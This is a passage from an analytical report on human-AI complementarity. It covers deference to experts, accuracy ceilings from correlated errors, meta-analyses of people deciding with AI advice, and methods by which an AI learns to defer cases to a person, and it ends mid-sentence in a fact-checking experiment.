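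Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that matching an expert's probability exactly is too strict a standard for deference. The standard becomes inconsistent when the expert is unsure whether her own opinions are the ones to trust, because assuming that they are means assuming something she doubts. They suggest a practical test, under which you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather use her probabilities than your own.

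They prove that this test is equivalent to two others. The first is that you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The second, which they call total trust, is that if you learn the expert's estimate of something is at least a certain value, your own estimate becomes at least that value too.

A listener can meet this standard on a particular subject and still improve on the expert. In an example from *local trust*, a blog post based on the paper, a listener initially puts the chance of rain at 40%. The listener moves to 75% on learning that a forecaster puts it at 75% or more, but only to 70% on learning that the forecaster puts it at exactly 75%.

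Suppose that over 100 days Alice says 75% on 40 days, and it rains on 28 of them. She says 100% on 8 days, and it rains on all 8. It rains on only 4 of the other 52. Each day there is a bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%. A listener who ignores Alice never bets and earns nothing. A listener who takes her probabilities at face value bets on 48 days and earns 36 × 28 − 12 × 72 = $144. A listener who knows that it rains on only 70% of the days when she says 75% bets only on the 8 days when she says 100%, and earns $224.

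Letting Alice decide is therefore better than ignoring her, and correcting her figures is better still. An AI user is often in the same position. For example, the user may know less than the AI about tax law but still have a useful idea of how often the AI's "75%" claims have turned out to be true.

### The most that choosing between two answers can achieve

A user who always chooses either their own answer or the AI's will be wrong whenever both are wrong, so their accuracy can be at most one minus the chance that both are wrong. For example, if the user and the AI are each right 90% of the time and are both wrong on 5% of questions, the user can reach at most 95% accuracy.

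Out of 1,000 questions, both advisors are right on 850, both are wrong on 50, and each is the only one right on 50. Someone who tossed a coin in the 100 cases where only one is right would get 900 questions right on average, the same as either advisor alone. Any improvement on that depends on knowing whom to believe in those 100 cases, and reaching the ceiling of 950 requires choosing correctly in all of them.

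The ceiling depends on how strongly the errors go together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. In the running example, with error rates of 20% and 10%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*. Independent errors give a ceiling of 98%. A correlation of 0.4 lowers it to 93.2%, and at 0.67 it is 90%, because the user is then wrong on every question the AI gets wrong and can never usefully overrule it.

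With a correlation of 0.4, only the AI is right on 132 of 1,000 questions, and only the user is right on 32. The AI is therefore right in about 80% of these disagreements. Always following it gives 900 right answers, and a user who is very good at spotting when to override it could gain at most 32 more.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also propose a critical correlation above which no way of weighing the two parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. This part of the paper is much less dependable, because the proofs are only sketches and the formula is exact only for parties that do little better than chance. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a critical value of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu do make the useful point that the ceiling applies only to choosing between existing answers. A user and an AI who discuss a problem may arrive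 at a third answer that neither had at first.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

It seems natural to settle disagreements by confidence, with the user giving way when the AI is surer and standing firm otherwise. This can fail even when both parties are perfectly calibrated. Suppose they answer 30 questions:

| Questions | AI's confidence | AI right | User's confidence | User right | Right when following the more confident |
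|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 20 | 95% | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 90% | 7 | 80% | 8 | 7 |
| All 30 | | 27 | | 27 | 26 |

Suppose an AI and a user answer the same 30 questions. The AI gives 90% confidence every time and gets 27 right. The user also gets 27 right: 19 of the 20 answers given at 95% confidence and 8 of the 10 given at 80%. Following whoever is more confident on each question gets only 26 right, because it replaces the user's 10 less confident answers with the AI's, and the AI is right on only 7 of those questions.

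The AI's 90% accuracy is an average over all 30 questions. When the user is 95% sure, the AI is always right. When the user is 80% sure, the AI is right only 70% of the time. A user who compares their own confidence with the AI's 90% and goes with the higher figure will therefore rely on the less accurate answer in both groups.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn the parties' calibrated probabilities into a final answer to a yes-or-no question. They prove that any such rule will do worse than the less accurate party on some set of questions, unless it in effect always follows the same party. This applies to averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and multiplying odds from a fixed starting point.

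The proof builds questions on which overruling someone is a mistake. Averaging 40% and 80% gives 60%, for example, so a rule that averages will answer yes when the user gives yes 40% and the AI gives it 80%. Now suppose there are 17 questions of the following kinds:

| Questions | True answer | User's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% | 60% |
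| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The user and the AI are both calibrated. The user gives a 40% probability of yes on five questions, two of which have the answer yes, and the AI gives 80% on 15 questions, 12 of which have the answer yes. The user alone gets 15 right, the AI gets 14, and averaging gets 14 because it results in a yes every time. On the first three questions, averaging replaces the user's correct answer with a wrong one.

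If we add 17 more questions with the roles of the user and the AI swapped, the averaging rule mistakenly overrules the AI as well as the user. Over all 34 questions, each party alone gets 29 right, while averaging gets 28. Peng and colleagues show how to construct a set of questions like this, where combining the answers does worse than either party alone, for any rule that sometimes overrules each party.

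An exception applies when one party is certain. A calibrated party that assigns 100% to an answer is right every time, whatever the other party thinks, so one party can make the decisions while the other overrides only when certain. In the 30-question example, 95% confidence was not enough to justify overriding. The exception is narrower in practice than in the theorem, because real models assign nearly 100% to many wrong answers. A user can come closer to real certainty by finding an outright mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up.

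Peng and colleagues see two ways that combining your judgement with an AI's answer can work, one of which is for your errors to be independent of the AI's. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI err independently, and different AI models often make the same mistakes.

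The other remedy is data on how the user and the AI perform together. In the 30-question example, a record of past answers would show that the AI does better when the user is 95% sure, and that the user does better when they are only 80% sure. Following whichever does better in each group would get 28 questions right, more than either gets alone. Elga's rule also depends on this information, because it is based on how often each has been right in a given kind of disagreement.

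A user who wants such a record should write down their own answer, and how confident they are in it, before looking at the AI's answer. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80% would probably take hundreds of questions of each kind.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also measures accuracy only by the number of right answers. If probability forecasts are scored by squared error instead, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the less accurate one. Averaging is therefore safer for someone estimating the chance of a recession than for someone who has to answer yes or no.

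### When the AI's quality is unknown

When a model or task is new, the user often has no record of the AI's accuracy. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a rational person can still guarantee in that case. In their example, a scientist uses a language model to predict the results of experiments. It is easy to collect hundreds of predictions and compare them with the scientist's own, but running the experiments to find out who was right is expensive. The scientist therefore knows how the two sets of predictions relate to each other, but has only a lower limit on how well the AI's predictions track the actual results.

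If a person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, there is a rule for combining their predictions that makes some use of the AI and never does worse on average than ignoring it. This holds whatever the AI's true quality, within an assumed limit. The person first removes the part of the AI's prediction that their own already accounts for, then adjusts their own prediction slightly in the direction of what is left.

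Positive correlation makes this harder. Let *γ* be the largest covariance between the two errors that the person thinks possible, *δ* the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and *v* the share of the variation in the person's own predictions that is noise. Covariance is like correlation but depends on the scale of measurement. For prediction under squared error, a safe rule exists only if

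*γ* < *δv*.

With *δ* = 0.5, a person whose predictions are half noise can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.25, while the limit is 0.05 for someone whose predictions are a tenth noise. The more accurate a person's own predictions are, the harder it is to justify listening to an AI of uncertain quality. If the person knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would be useful.

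Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder's standard is guaranteed augmentation, meaning that the person and the AI together are certain to do better than the person alone. A user who fails to meet this standard may still gain from the AI on average. They do not compare the combination with the AI alone.

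### A model of human and machine errors

With a record of past answers, you can estimate how much your errors overlap with the AI's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues did this for image recognition in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They distorted 1,200 photographs with four levels of noise and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. Each person also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers did the same task and gave a probability for every category.

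In their statistical model, each party has a hidden score for every category. The right category tends to have a higher score than the others, but noise can push a wrong one to the top. The noise in the two parties' scores may be correlated. Using images with known answers, the model estimates how accurate each party is, how strong the correlation is, and how the people's three confidence levels relate to their hidden scores. It then uses these estimates to calculate the most probable category for each new image.

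The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. People and machines found different images difficult, so a mixed pair had more to gain from combining answers.

Let *a* and *b* measure how clearly each party's scores separate the right category from the wrong ones. If the noise is equally large for both, the strength of the pair is

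√((*a*² + *b*² − 2*ρab*)/(1 − *ρ*²)).

If each member of a pair has a strength of 1, a person and a machine with a correlation of 0.4 have a combined strength of 1.20, while two people with a correlation of 0.7 have 1.08. If the machine's strength falls to 0.6, the combined strength of the person and machine drops to 1.02, and a second person would be more useful. At 0.4, the machine adds nothing. In general, the weaker member stops helping when the ratio of its strength to the stronger member's falls to the correlation.

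For Steyvers and colleagues, complementarity means that a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which differs from this report's usual sense. They found this only within a fairly narrow band, where the person and the machine were about equally good. By the formula above, with correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, the weaker party needs at least 79% of the stronger one's strength. If the person's and the machine's errors were uncorrelated, 42% would be enough. Within the band, the less accurate party is still worth including, whether it is the person or the machine.

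They also measured how much the combination gains from knowing more than the two answers:

| Information used besides the two answers | Accuracy, least distorted images | Accuracy, most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Machine's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| Both, and which categories each party tends to confuse | 93.3% | 74.8% |

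Confidence ratings helped most on the hardest images, where even a simple rating of low, medium or high from the person raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and took almost no effort.

The people in this study never saw the machine's answers. A computer later combined their answers with the machine's, using parameters estimated from known cases, so the results show how accurate the combination can be, not how well people would combine the answers themselves. The classifiers were also much older than today's models, and the distorted photographs may have made human and machine errors unusually different. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studies a harder case, predicting neuroscience results, where language models are already more accurate than people. A person can improve on the model's accuracy there only if they are right on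 enough of the questions it gets wrong and their confidence indicates which questions those are.

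## How well people decide with AI advice

The calculations so far show what a person could gain by using an AI's answers well. In experiments, people do better on average with AI advice than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

Suppose the user in the running example is right 80% of the time alone and 86% of the time after seeing the AI's answers. This improvement over working alone is called augmentation. But the AI alone is right 90% of the time, so the pair has not achieved complementarity, which requires being more accurate than both the user alone and the AI alone. If each wrong answer loses 100, the user's changes to the AI's answers raise the average loss per answer from 10 to 14, not counting the user's effort.

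The right comparison depends on the options available. Complementarity matters when a person is free to let the AI decide. If the law requires a doctor to make the final decision, augmentation is the more useful measure.

To average results from many experiments, researchers need a common scale, because one experiment may count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in house prices. They often use Hedges' *g*:

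*g* = (average score with AI − average score of the comparison)/standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for small samples. If people average 70 points with AI and 65 without it, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average person with AI would then do better than about 69% of people without it. A negative *g* means that people with AI did worse than the comparison. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

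### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large synthesis, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

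The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

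They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) on different tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, better than either the people or the AI alone. If the errors were independent, always choosing correctly when the two answers differed would have given 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Both tasks left room to do better than people or the AI alone, but people did so only on the birds, which they were already good at identifying.

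Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

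Most of those experiments used older AI systems that could not generate text. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Almost none of these papers were in the first synthesis, but the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone (171 effect sizes), people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

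These 171 are less than a tenth of the total, so most experiments on generative AI cannot show whether people add anything to what the AI would do alone. The 171 come from 54 experiments. Leaving out the eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

In the update, AI helped people much more when it was better at the task than they were, which was mainly the case in decision tasks. Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, perhaps because explanations make people accept more answers from an AI that is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each of these factors separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat the results as ideas for future experiments.

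AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company redid samples of this work. It agreed with 90% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper based on its abstract, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes taken from 30 papers. The two models could share some errors, but the results closely match the earlier synthesis, which people did by hand, so a serious mistake in the overall pattern is less likely.

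### How much the averages can tell a user

Comparing the combination with the better party is slightly biased against the combination. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good, and an experiment estimates each one's average from 50 scores. One average will be higher by luck, and the experimenter will compare the combination with that one. With independent, bell-shaped scores, the higher average exceeds the true value by about 0.08 standard deviations. A combination as good as either party would therefore get an average *g* of about −0.08.

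This bias is larger in small experiments and nearly disappears when one party is clearly better, because luck then rarely changes which average is higher. It probably accounts for some, but not most, of the −0.35. The comparison with people alone does not have this bias, but it may overstate the gains if researchers are more likely to publish good results. That could explain why smaller experiments showed larger gains in both syntheses.

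A bigger limitation is that the results vary widely between experiments. In the update, only about 6% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone came from sampling error. The rest came from real differences in the tasks, people and AI systems. The average of −0.35 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular doctor or programmer. It is more useful as evidence that a person who reviews an AI's answers doesn't necessarily improve them.

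Most participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the first synthesis. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

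With feedback, the estimated *g* against the better party was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also gave explanations, the estimates were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Perhaps people can learn from feedback which explanations to believe.

None of the studies varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between them could explain these results. The estimate for explanations with feedback also rests on just 24 effect sizes. Still, in three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from. The averages may therefore not apply to someone who has used the same AI for months and regularly finds out which answers were wrong.

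### Doctors who would have scored higher by copying the AI

Medicine has some of the clearest examples of people performing worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

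*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a newer model and more realistic cases. Its 100 cases came from real messages in which a generalist asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

The researchers then asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for six cases each. The physicians could use only conventional resources for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and use any tool they liked for the remaining two. The score combined the share of a physician's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that the physician recommended, and it gave more weight to more serious errors.

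Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI. The gain was larger among those who used it, although they may have differed from the others in other ways. But the physicians scored below leading models working alone on the same cases. Those who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left out appropriate actions that it suggested. The physicians also thought of some appropriate actions that the AI missed.

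Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included the AI's valuable suggestions, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI, which shows that each had something to contribute. But the calculation uses the specialists' ratings to identify the good suggestions. The physicians did not have those ratings, so part of the calculated gain was never available to them.

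A more structured procedure may help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made their own assessment. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources.

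The AI alone scored 90%. The difference from the clinicians' scores was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real shortfall of five points. The result is clear evidence of augmentation but no evidence of complementarity.

People without medical training can fall even further short of the AI's accuracy. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people to identify the likely condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. Some had help from one of three older models, including GPT-4o. On their own, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did much worse. A model's accuracy when tested alone can therefore be a poor predictor of how well people will do with its help.

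### A gain over people alone is only half the comparison

A large, successful trial can leave the question of complementarity open. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. The AI-supported group did not have more false alarms.

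The trial is strong evidence that AI support improved screening. But radiologists took part in both groups, and no group used the AI alone, so the results don't show whether the radiologists and the AI achieved complementarity. They did if the AI alone would have found 77% of the cancers with as few false alarms, but if it would have found 84%, the radiologists' decisions lowered the detection rate.

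Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed other clinical data from six settings with results for clinicians alone, the model alone and clinicians with the model. In all six, clinicians with the model did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that this pattern is common.

This comparison is harder for an organisation that already uses AI, because it sees how its staff perform with AI but not how they or the AI would have done alone on the same cases. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing one random selection of cases without the AI and another without the person. The organisation should keep the combination only if it clearly outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

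They also work out how to choose which cases to redo when the budget is limited. A case should be more likely to be chosen if its result is hard to predict, and less likely if redoing it is expensive. The chance falls with the square root of the cost, so a case that costs four times as much should be redone half as often. More of the budget should go to whichever comparison is harder to settle. In their tests, the method worked best when one comparison was clearly harder than the other, and could do worse than a simpler method when the two comparisons were about equally hard.

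### An experiment in which people beat the AI

Complementarity does occur. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a game based on real clothing sales. In each period, the player decided how many units of a product to order. Sales brought in money, unsold stock cost money to store, and some orders took time to arrive or never arrived. The score was the player's profit as a share of the profit possible with perfect foresight.

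Each player handled up to three products, with a different arrangement for each. A standard ordering formula provided a recommendation every time.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
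| The language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who saw the model's recommendation and made the final decision earned about 10% more than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. They seem to have improved on the model by noticing the same sorts of things it had been good at detecting. They changed its orders after sudden jumps in demand, allowed for the seasons when ordering a blazer, and sometimes realised that a missing order would never arrive. People who could only give the model advice every few periods did not improve its results.

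The person and the model were about equally good in this game, unlike the physicians and the AI in the medical experiments. In the previous section's image experiment, combining answers also worked best when the two parties were close in ability.

The "person alone" still had the formula's recommendation, so the experiment measures what the language model adds to an existing tool. That comparison makes sense for a company that already uses such formulas, but it doesn't show how well people would decide without any help.

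People with AI advice can also average more than either people alone or the AI alone, even when no one beats both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose half the players would score 40 alone, the other half would score 60, and the AI would score 50. If the weaker players copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the weaker players score 50 and the stronger ones 60, for an average of 55. People alone and the AI alone would each average 50.

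Baek and colleagues wanted to rule this out. They could not observe the same person playing the same product with and without the model, but they could compare the two groups. Suppose 70% of people would score 50 or less using the better of their own decisions and the AI's, but only 40% score 50 or less when working with the AI. Then at least 30% of people must score higher working with the AI than they would using the better of the two alone.

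By this method, at least 30%, 36% and 60% of people gained on the three products. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they are based on the largest gap between two sets of scores, which can be sizeable by chance when each arrangement has only about 20 players per product. The average gain over the better of a person's own score and the model's was clearly positive for only one product, and slightly negative for another.

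### Separating two kinds of loss

To find out why people usually make worse decisions than the AI, Guo and colleagues compare them with the rational decision-maker described in the first section, who has the same information. They measure how much of the shortfall people could have avoided and split it into two parts.

Suppose the user and the AI in the running example answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions separately, and their errors are independent. They agree on 740 questions and are right on 720 of them. They disagree on the other 260, where the AI is right 180 times and the user 80 times. The user feels sure of their own answer on 100 of these 260 questions and is right on 60 of them, but feels unsure on the other 160 and is right on 20.

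The rational baseline is the result of always following the better party, which gives 900 right answers. The rational benchmark is the best result from using all the signals. A rational decision-maker would keep the user's answer in the 100 disagreements where the user felt sure and follow the AI in the other 160, for a total of 720 + 60 + 140 = 920 right answers.

Under the common definition of appropriate reliance, the rational decision-maker would still have made 60 mistakes in these disagreements, by rejecting 40 correct AI answers and accepting 20 wrong ones.

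Suppose the actual user follows the AI in only 120 of the 260 disagreements, 40 where the user felt sure and 80 where the user felt unsure. If those 120 cases are a random selection within each group, the user gets 852 right, which is more than the user would get alone but fewer than the AI gets.

| Decision rule | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The user alone | 800 |
| The user's actual decisions with AI | 852 |
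| Following the AI in 120 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 890 |
| Rational baseline: always following the AI | 900 |
| Rational benchmark | 920 |

The user gets 852 answers right, 68 fewer than the benchmark of 920. The user loses 30 of these by following the AI too rarely, since anyone who follows it in only 120 disagreements can get at most 890 right. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance loss. The user loses the other 38, the discrimination loss, by following the AI in the wrong disagreements.

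The two losses need different remedies. Telling users how accurate the AI is could reduce reliance loss, but it may not show them which answers to accept. A user who followed the AI in the rational number of disagreements, 160, but chose them at random would get only about 862 right.

### Three experiments revisited

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three well-known experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In every condition that showed the AI's answer, participants would have done better by always following it. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained only slightly from using the participants' opinions as well. The AI was so much better than the participants that there was almost no chance of finding complementarity in this experiment.

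An experiment with a much stronger AI can produce a large negative *g*, but it can hardly produce a large positive one, even if people use the advice well. Some of the average shortfall in the syntheses therefore reflects researchers' choice of tasks and AI systems.

In the same data, people made better decisions when they were told how accurate the AI was than when the words that had influenced its answer were highlighted. The reliance loss was similar in both cases, but people who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

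The second experiment, by Bansal and others in 2021, used questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, and people using it were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. People accepted more of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanations, so the researchers suspected that over-reliance was limiting their accuracy.

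The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so advising them to trust it less overall would hardly have helped. They achieved complementarity but captured only a small part of the possible gain.

In the third study, by Fogliato and others, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. By Guo and colleagues' measure, people who predicted first came closer to the rational level of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Predicting first may therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI without helping people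 spot its errors.

All three reanalyses depend on an estimate of what a rational decision-maker could have known, which is difficult to make when every case is different. If each hotel review appears only once in the data, a calculation that treats the data as complete knowledge assumes the decision-maker knew whether the AI was right about that review. This sets the benchmark too high and exaggerates people's losses. Grouping similar cases avoids this but may discard useful details and set the benchmark too low. Guo and colleagues report the higher benchmark and say the lower one supports the same conclusions. The finding that people chose the wrong occasions to rely on the AI is therefore more dependable than any exact figure for how much they lost.

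### What complementarity is evidence for

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity is better understood as evidence of reliability than as the goal of combining people with AI, which is how researchers often treat it. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor using AI usually can't check it, and nobody can measure complementarity for that one diagnosis without knowing the right answer. But the patient can ask whether diagnoses made this way are usually right.

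Ferrario and colleagues build on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. They treat the doctor and the AI, working together in a set way, as a single process. If the two have repeatedly done better together than either would have alone, this suggests that they correct each other's mistakes, which gives the patient some reason to accept the result.

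In one example, a student named Jack does his mathematics homework with an unreliable language model. He asks it for alternative calculations, tests unusual cases and compares its answers with his textbook. He often catches the model's errors, and it sometimes catches his. A classmate who copies Jack's answers has some reason to trust them, although the model alone would deserve little trust.

The most serious objection is that complementarity only measures how well a person and an AI do together relative to how well each does alone. If the person is right 40% of the time, the AI 45% and the two together 50%, they have achieved complementarity but are still wrong half the time. Nobody can improve on a perfect AI, so a person who always follows one is completely reliable without achieving complementarity.

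Ferrario and colleagues accept both points. They conclude that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. It should count alongside other evidence, such as proper testing, training for users and monitoring after updates. This answers the objection but gives complementarity a much smaller role. A patient who knows that the doctor and the AI are right 95% of the time learns little more from hearing that the doctor alone would be right 93% of the time. The comparison is much more useful to the hospital, which must decide whether the doctor, the AI or both should make the diagnosis.

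The hospital also has to consider whether the improvement justifies the resources it takes. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the resources used in working together from the reduction in errors, after converting both to the same unit. Suppose that in the running example the user and the AI together are wrong 8% of the time, compared with 10% for the AI alone. This saves 2 per answer. If the user's involvement takes effort worth 5, the pair has achieved complementarity, but the user would do better to accept the AI's answers.

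## Dividing cases between the person and the AI

In most of the experiments described so far, a person saw the AI's answer to every case and made the final decision. Another option is to divide the cases, so that the AI decides some alone and the person decides the rest. People then no longer have to judge which of the AI's answers to follow, a judgment they often get wrong.

In the running example, suppose the AI decides the 800 unflagged questions and the user decides the 200 flagged ones. The AI makes 30 errors on its questions, and the user makes 40 on theirs if they are also right 80% of the time on flagged questions. Together they get 930 of the 1,000 questions right, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 800 for the user alone. Nobody has to combine two answers to the same question.

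This gain in accuracy may still not justify the effort. Answering a flagged question reduces the average loss by 15 (from 35 to 20) but takes effort worth 20, so leaving everything to the AI would have a lower expected loss. The user may also find the flagged questions hard. If the user got 40% of them wrong, they would make 80 errors, compared with the AI's 70. Dividing cases well therefore requires knowing how often the person is right on the cases that the AI would hand over.

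### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. In this method, an AI system learns both to answer cases and to choose which ones to pass to a person. They prove that abstention rules such as Chow's, which assign the same penalty to every declined case, are a special case of learning to defer in which the person does equally well on every case.

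A model may be poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A system that uses only the model's confidence to divide cases would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The model should pass on cases more readily when they involve another illness that the doctor knows very well. If the doctor's decisions are biased against one group of patients, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases.

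Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that accuracy is highest when the AI hands over every case in which the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. If the AI gives its diagnosis a 70% chance of being right and the doctor is right on 80% of such cases, the doctor should decide. A designer can also add a penalty for using the doctor's time.

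The harder problem is training a system to follow this rule when it has only past cases, their correct answers and the person's decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "hand over" as one more possible answer, so that the system's probabilities for all the answers and for handing over add up to 1. The training loss for each past case is

−log *p*(correct answer) − *r* log *p*(hand over),

where *r* is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. They prove that minimising the average loss leads to the best division, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Suppose the true probabilities of two diagnoses are 70% and 30%, and the doctor is right 80% of the time. The three numbers add up to 1.8, so the trained system gives 0.7/1.8 = 39% to the likelier diagnosis, 0.3/1.8 = 17% to the other, and 0.8/1.8 = 44% to handing over. Handing over has the highest value, so the doctor decides.

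Training a simple model to classify and defer together can also help it specialise. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's examples, the person classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model is too simple to handle both. If the model is trained to classify without taking the person into account, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Joint training can instead fit it to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

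These methods assume that the person's accuracy stays the same, but people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues trained a system to track whether the person's recent decisions were right and adjust the division of cases accordingly. It improved accuracy in tests, but the experts in those tests were simulated. The system also learns about the person's accuracy only from the cases it hands over, so if it stopped handing them over, it could not detect when the person had recovered.

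### The fact-checking experiment

The way cases are divided can change people's accuracy, because how hard they work may depend on which cases they receive and what the AI tells them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for finding the best division that takes these changes in effort into account, and tests the method on fact-checking.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia pages. About 65% of the statements in the database were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated its estimates of the chance that each statement was true, and told participants that they had done so. Participants saw the AI's estimate for each statement, could search the web, and then gave their own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and saw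 the right answer after each statement.

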